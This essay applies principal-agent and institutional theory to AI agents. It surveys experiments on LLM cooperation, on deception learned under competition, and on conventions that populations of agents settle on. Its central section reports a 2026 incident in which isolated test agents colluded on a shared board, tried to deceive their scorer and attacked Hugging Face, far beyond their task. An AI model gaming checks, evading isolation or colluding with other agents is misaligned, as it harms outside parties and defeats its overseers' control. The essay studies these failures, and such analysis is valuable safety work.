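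They illustrate moral hazard with a goldmine. A good find is worth $2,000 to the mine's owner and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from 1/3 to 2/3. A wage of w dollars gives the worker a utility of √w, and hard work lowers that utility by 10. If the wage is the same for either find, the worker shirks, so the owner pays nothing and expects $1,000.

Now suppose the owner pays a bonus w only for a good find. The worker prefers hard work if

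(2/3)√w − 10 ≥ (1/3)√w,

which requires w to be at least 900. The owner would then expect (2/3)(2,000 − 900) + (1/3)(500) = $900, less than without the bonus. (The paper gives a bonus of $100 as sufficient, but this leaves out the cost of hard work when the find is poor.) If the owner could watch the worker, it could pay $100 for hard work and expect $1,400. In this example, then, no bonus is worth paying, and monitoring is worth up to $400.

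Rauba and colleagues argue that supervisors of AI agents are in a similar position for three reasons. Each agent reads material that the supervisor never sees, a model's behavior is hard to predict from its parameters, and an agent may reveal only part of its reasoning, or none. The usual remedies are better monitoring, rewards tied to results, and tests that separate good agents from bad ones before they get the job.

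Contracts depend on the agent wanting what the supervisor can offer. Workers want money, but it is unclear what a bonus would mean to a language model whose run ends with the task. Training can make a model pursue a score, but the model may pursue the score instead of the result it is meant to measure. Testing also loses its value if an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test.

### Groups of language models in experiments

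All three designs assume that agents respond to incentives fairly predictably. Researchers can now test this assumption with language models. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues had groups of models share a fishery, a pasture and other common resources. Most groups exhausted them, and even the best model sustained them in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

Later experiments show that groups of agents can coordinate without central direction. In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied populations of 24 to 200 agents based on Llama models or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a shared list. They earned points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent had a record of only a few of its own recent encounters and was not told that it belonged to a population. Every population still settled on one name.

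The populations often favoured particular names even when individual agents showed no preference for them at first. A large enough minority that always used another name could also overturn an established convention. Language models can therefore solve an equilibrium selection problem if they interact often enough, but a small group may be able to choose the equilibrium for everyone.

Models from different developers behave differently when cooperation is risky. Also in 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which strategies with higher scores became more common. They pitted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's kept cooperating, which hurt their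 scores in hostile populations, and Anthropic's were the most forgiving.

Google's models came closest to the theory, in which a selfish player defects when the match is likely to end soon. Many of the models' nearly 32,000 written explanations discussed how long the match might last and what the opponent was like. Models that can reason about the same incentives may therefore still act differently because of how their developers trained them.

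Communication can help agents cooperate, but not reliably. Madmoun and Lahlou tested four agents in a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but a player who cooperates does badly if the others do not. Letting each agent send a single word raised cooperation from 0 to 48.3 per cent. A truthful message in this game helps both the sender and the receivers, because cooperating is a best response to cooperation. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a selfish player would promise to cooperate and then defect.

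Competition between agents can harm people outside the game. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election campaign statements or social media posts that would win over audiences simulated by another language model. The models learned from the audience's choices.

| Task | Gain for the model | Change in its behaviour |
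|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models became less truthful even though they were instructed to stay truthful. Nobody had rewarded deception directly, but audiences sometimes preferred deceptive messages. El and Zou's result fits the argument that agents can serve their owners well and still produce an outcome that most people would reject. The models also faced no penalty for misleading the audience, which is the gap that harm pricing is meant to fill. However, the audiences were artificial and models have advanced much since these experiments, so the exact figures may not hold for human audiences or newer models.

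### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case of unplanned cooperation between AI agents occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

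Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They had found valid answers by other means within hours, but believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

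The agents built something like an organisation, which Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes as a sprawling hierarchy with its own management rules. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. While it was active, this successor sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the successor.

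Agents could claim ownership of shared files, ask others to hold off, and veto proposals. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate looked up how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well when another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signature without checking it.

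Some agents took risks with their own tasks to help the group. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or believed they were already disqualified, and asked them to run experiments that would probably make them fail. One volunteer went silent right after its test, and the others warned against repeating the test. Another tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. A recruiter urged it to keep its promise, saying the result could save hundreds of others, and it appears to have agreed.

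METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the scorer | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment | 25 |
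| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined.

The evidence has important gaps. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal research prototype not meant for release. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the team. The investigators depended on an agent that knew more than they did,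 which is the supervisor's problem that Rauba and colleagues describe.

### Why the agents helped one another

A common goal explains much of the cooperation. Every agent with an impossible task would have benefited from a way to deceive the scorer, and almost all the agents in METR's sample wanted information about one. But selfish agents with a common goal have a reason to let others do the work, and METR noticed no such free-riding. It also found very few explicit trades of favours.

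The sacrifices may have required only a little concern for others. Suppose an agent thinks its own chance of passing is 2 per cent, and that an experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, adding three expected passes. Even if the agent cares about another agent's success only 1 per cent as much as its own, it should volunteer, because it values those three passes at 0.03 of its own and can lose at most 0.02. Some agents reasoned this way, concluding that their own chances were already close to zero. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt because it thought it would probably pass and didn't want to endanger that.

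This concern may have come from shared training. About 95 per cent of the agents were instances of one model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Agents also understood each other's terse messages surprisingly easily, and twice independently invented the same kind of mailbox. Their shared mistake about the scorer may also have come from shared training, although they had read the same paper about the test and repeated the claim to one another.

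Once a behaviour had appeared, imitation helped it spread. One agent inspected another's mailbox and explicitly decided to copy the idea. Participation in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent after an agent confirmed on the board that a first step had worked. The reported success gave each reader a good reason to join, so the rise doesn't show that agents were merely copying one another.

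Correlated choice is the explanation closest to the theories of copies. An agent might help because it expects agents that reason as it does to help too. The absence of free-riding fits this explanation, but in the reasoning that METR quotes, agents wrote about altruism, fairness, commitments and obeying the group, not about what their own choice revealed about others' choices. Training copies to cooperate can produce the same behaviour without any agent reasoning from its similarity to the others.

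On this evidence, a common goal and shared training together best explain the cooperation. A clearer test would be to give the same impossible tasks to groups of models from different developers. If the models stopped cooperating, shared training or similarity would be the better explanation, whereas continued cooperation would favor the common goal.

### What carries over from human institutions

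The agents reinvented ownership, delegation, vetoes and signatures within days, which gives some reason to hope that human experience with institutions will be useful. But human institutions rely on facts about people that aren't true of software.

Two participants can cheat the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism by exaggerating together. A person needs an accomplice to do this, but the owner of an AI agent can register two copies of it. Copying also weakens punishment. A firm cares about its reputation because it expects to trade for years, but an agent at the end of its run has little to lose, which is why the recruiters looked for such agents. Penalties would probably have to fall on owners and developers, who are still there after the run ends.

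Shared weights undermine checks that depend on independent judgement. If three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of problems independently, all three miss only one problem in a thousand, but three copies that make the same mistakes still miss one in ten. If the reviewers are also inclined to help the agents they review, adding more of them does not solve the problem.

People can only promise to keep a commitment, but a simple program can prove that it will by showing its code. The agents on the message board were neural networks, which can't be read this way, so they had to rely on names, precedents and signatures, much as people do.

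The agents are faster and more numerous than their supervisors. Within three hours of the first message on the message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, while company boards, courts and regulators work in weeks or months. This imbalance may grow. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the effective computing power available for AI is increasing about tenfold a year. After ten years at that rate, developers could in principle run about ten billion instances for each one they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. They also list large collectives of agents as one of four routes to systems more capable than big human organisations.

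Rules that are good for a group's members may be bad for everyone else. The agents' conventions made the attack on Hugging Face more efficient, and nobody on the board represented the company. Harm pricing has the same weakness if the people harmed cannot bid, and a mediator that maximises the owners' total payoff leaves out everyone who owns no agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between two systems that monitor each other, the fine on defectors would even encourage them to collude. The designer of such an institution therefore has to decide whose losses count before setting a price on them.
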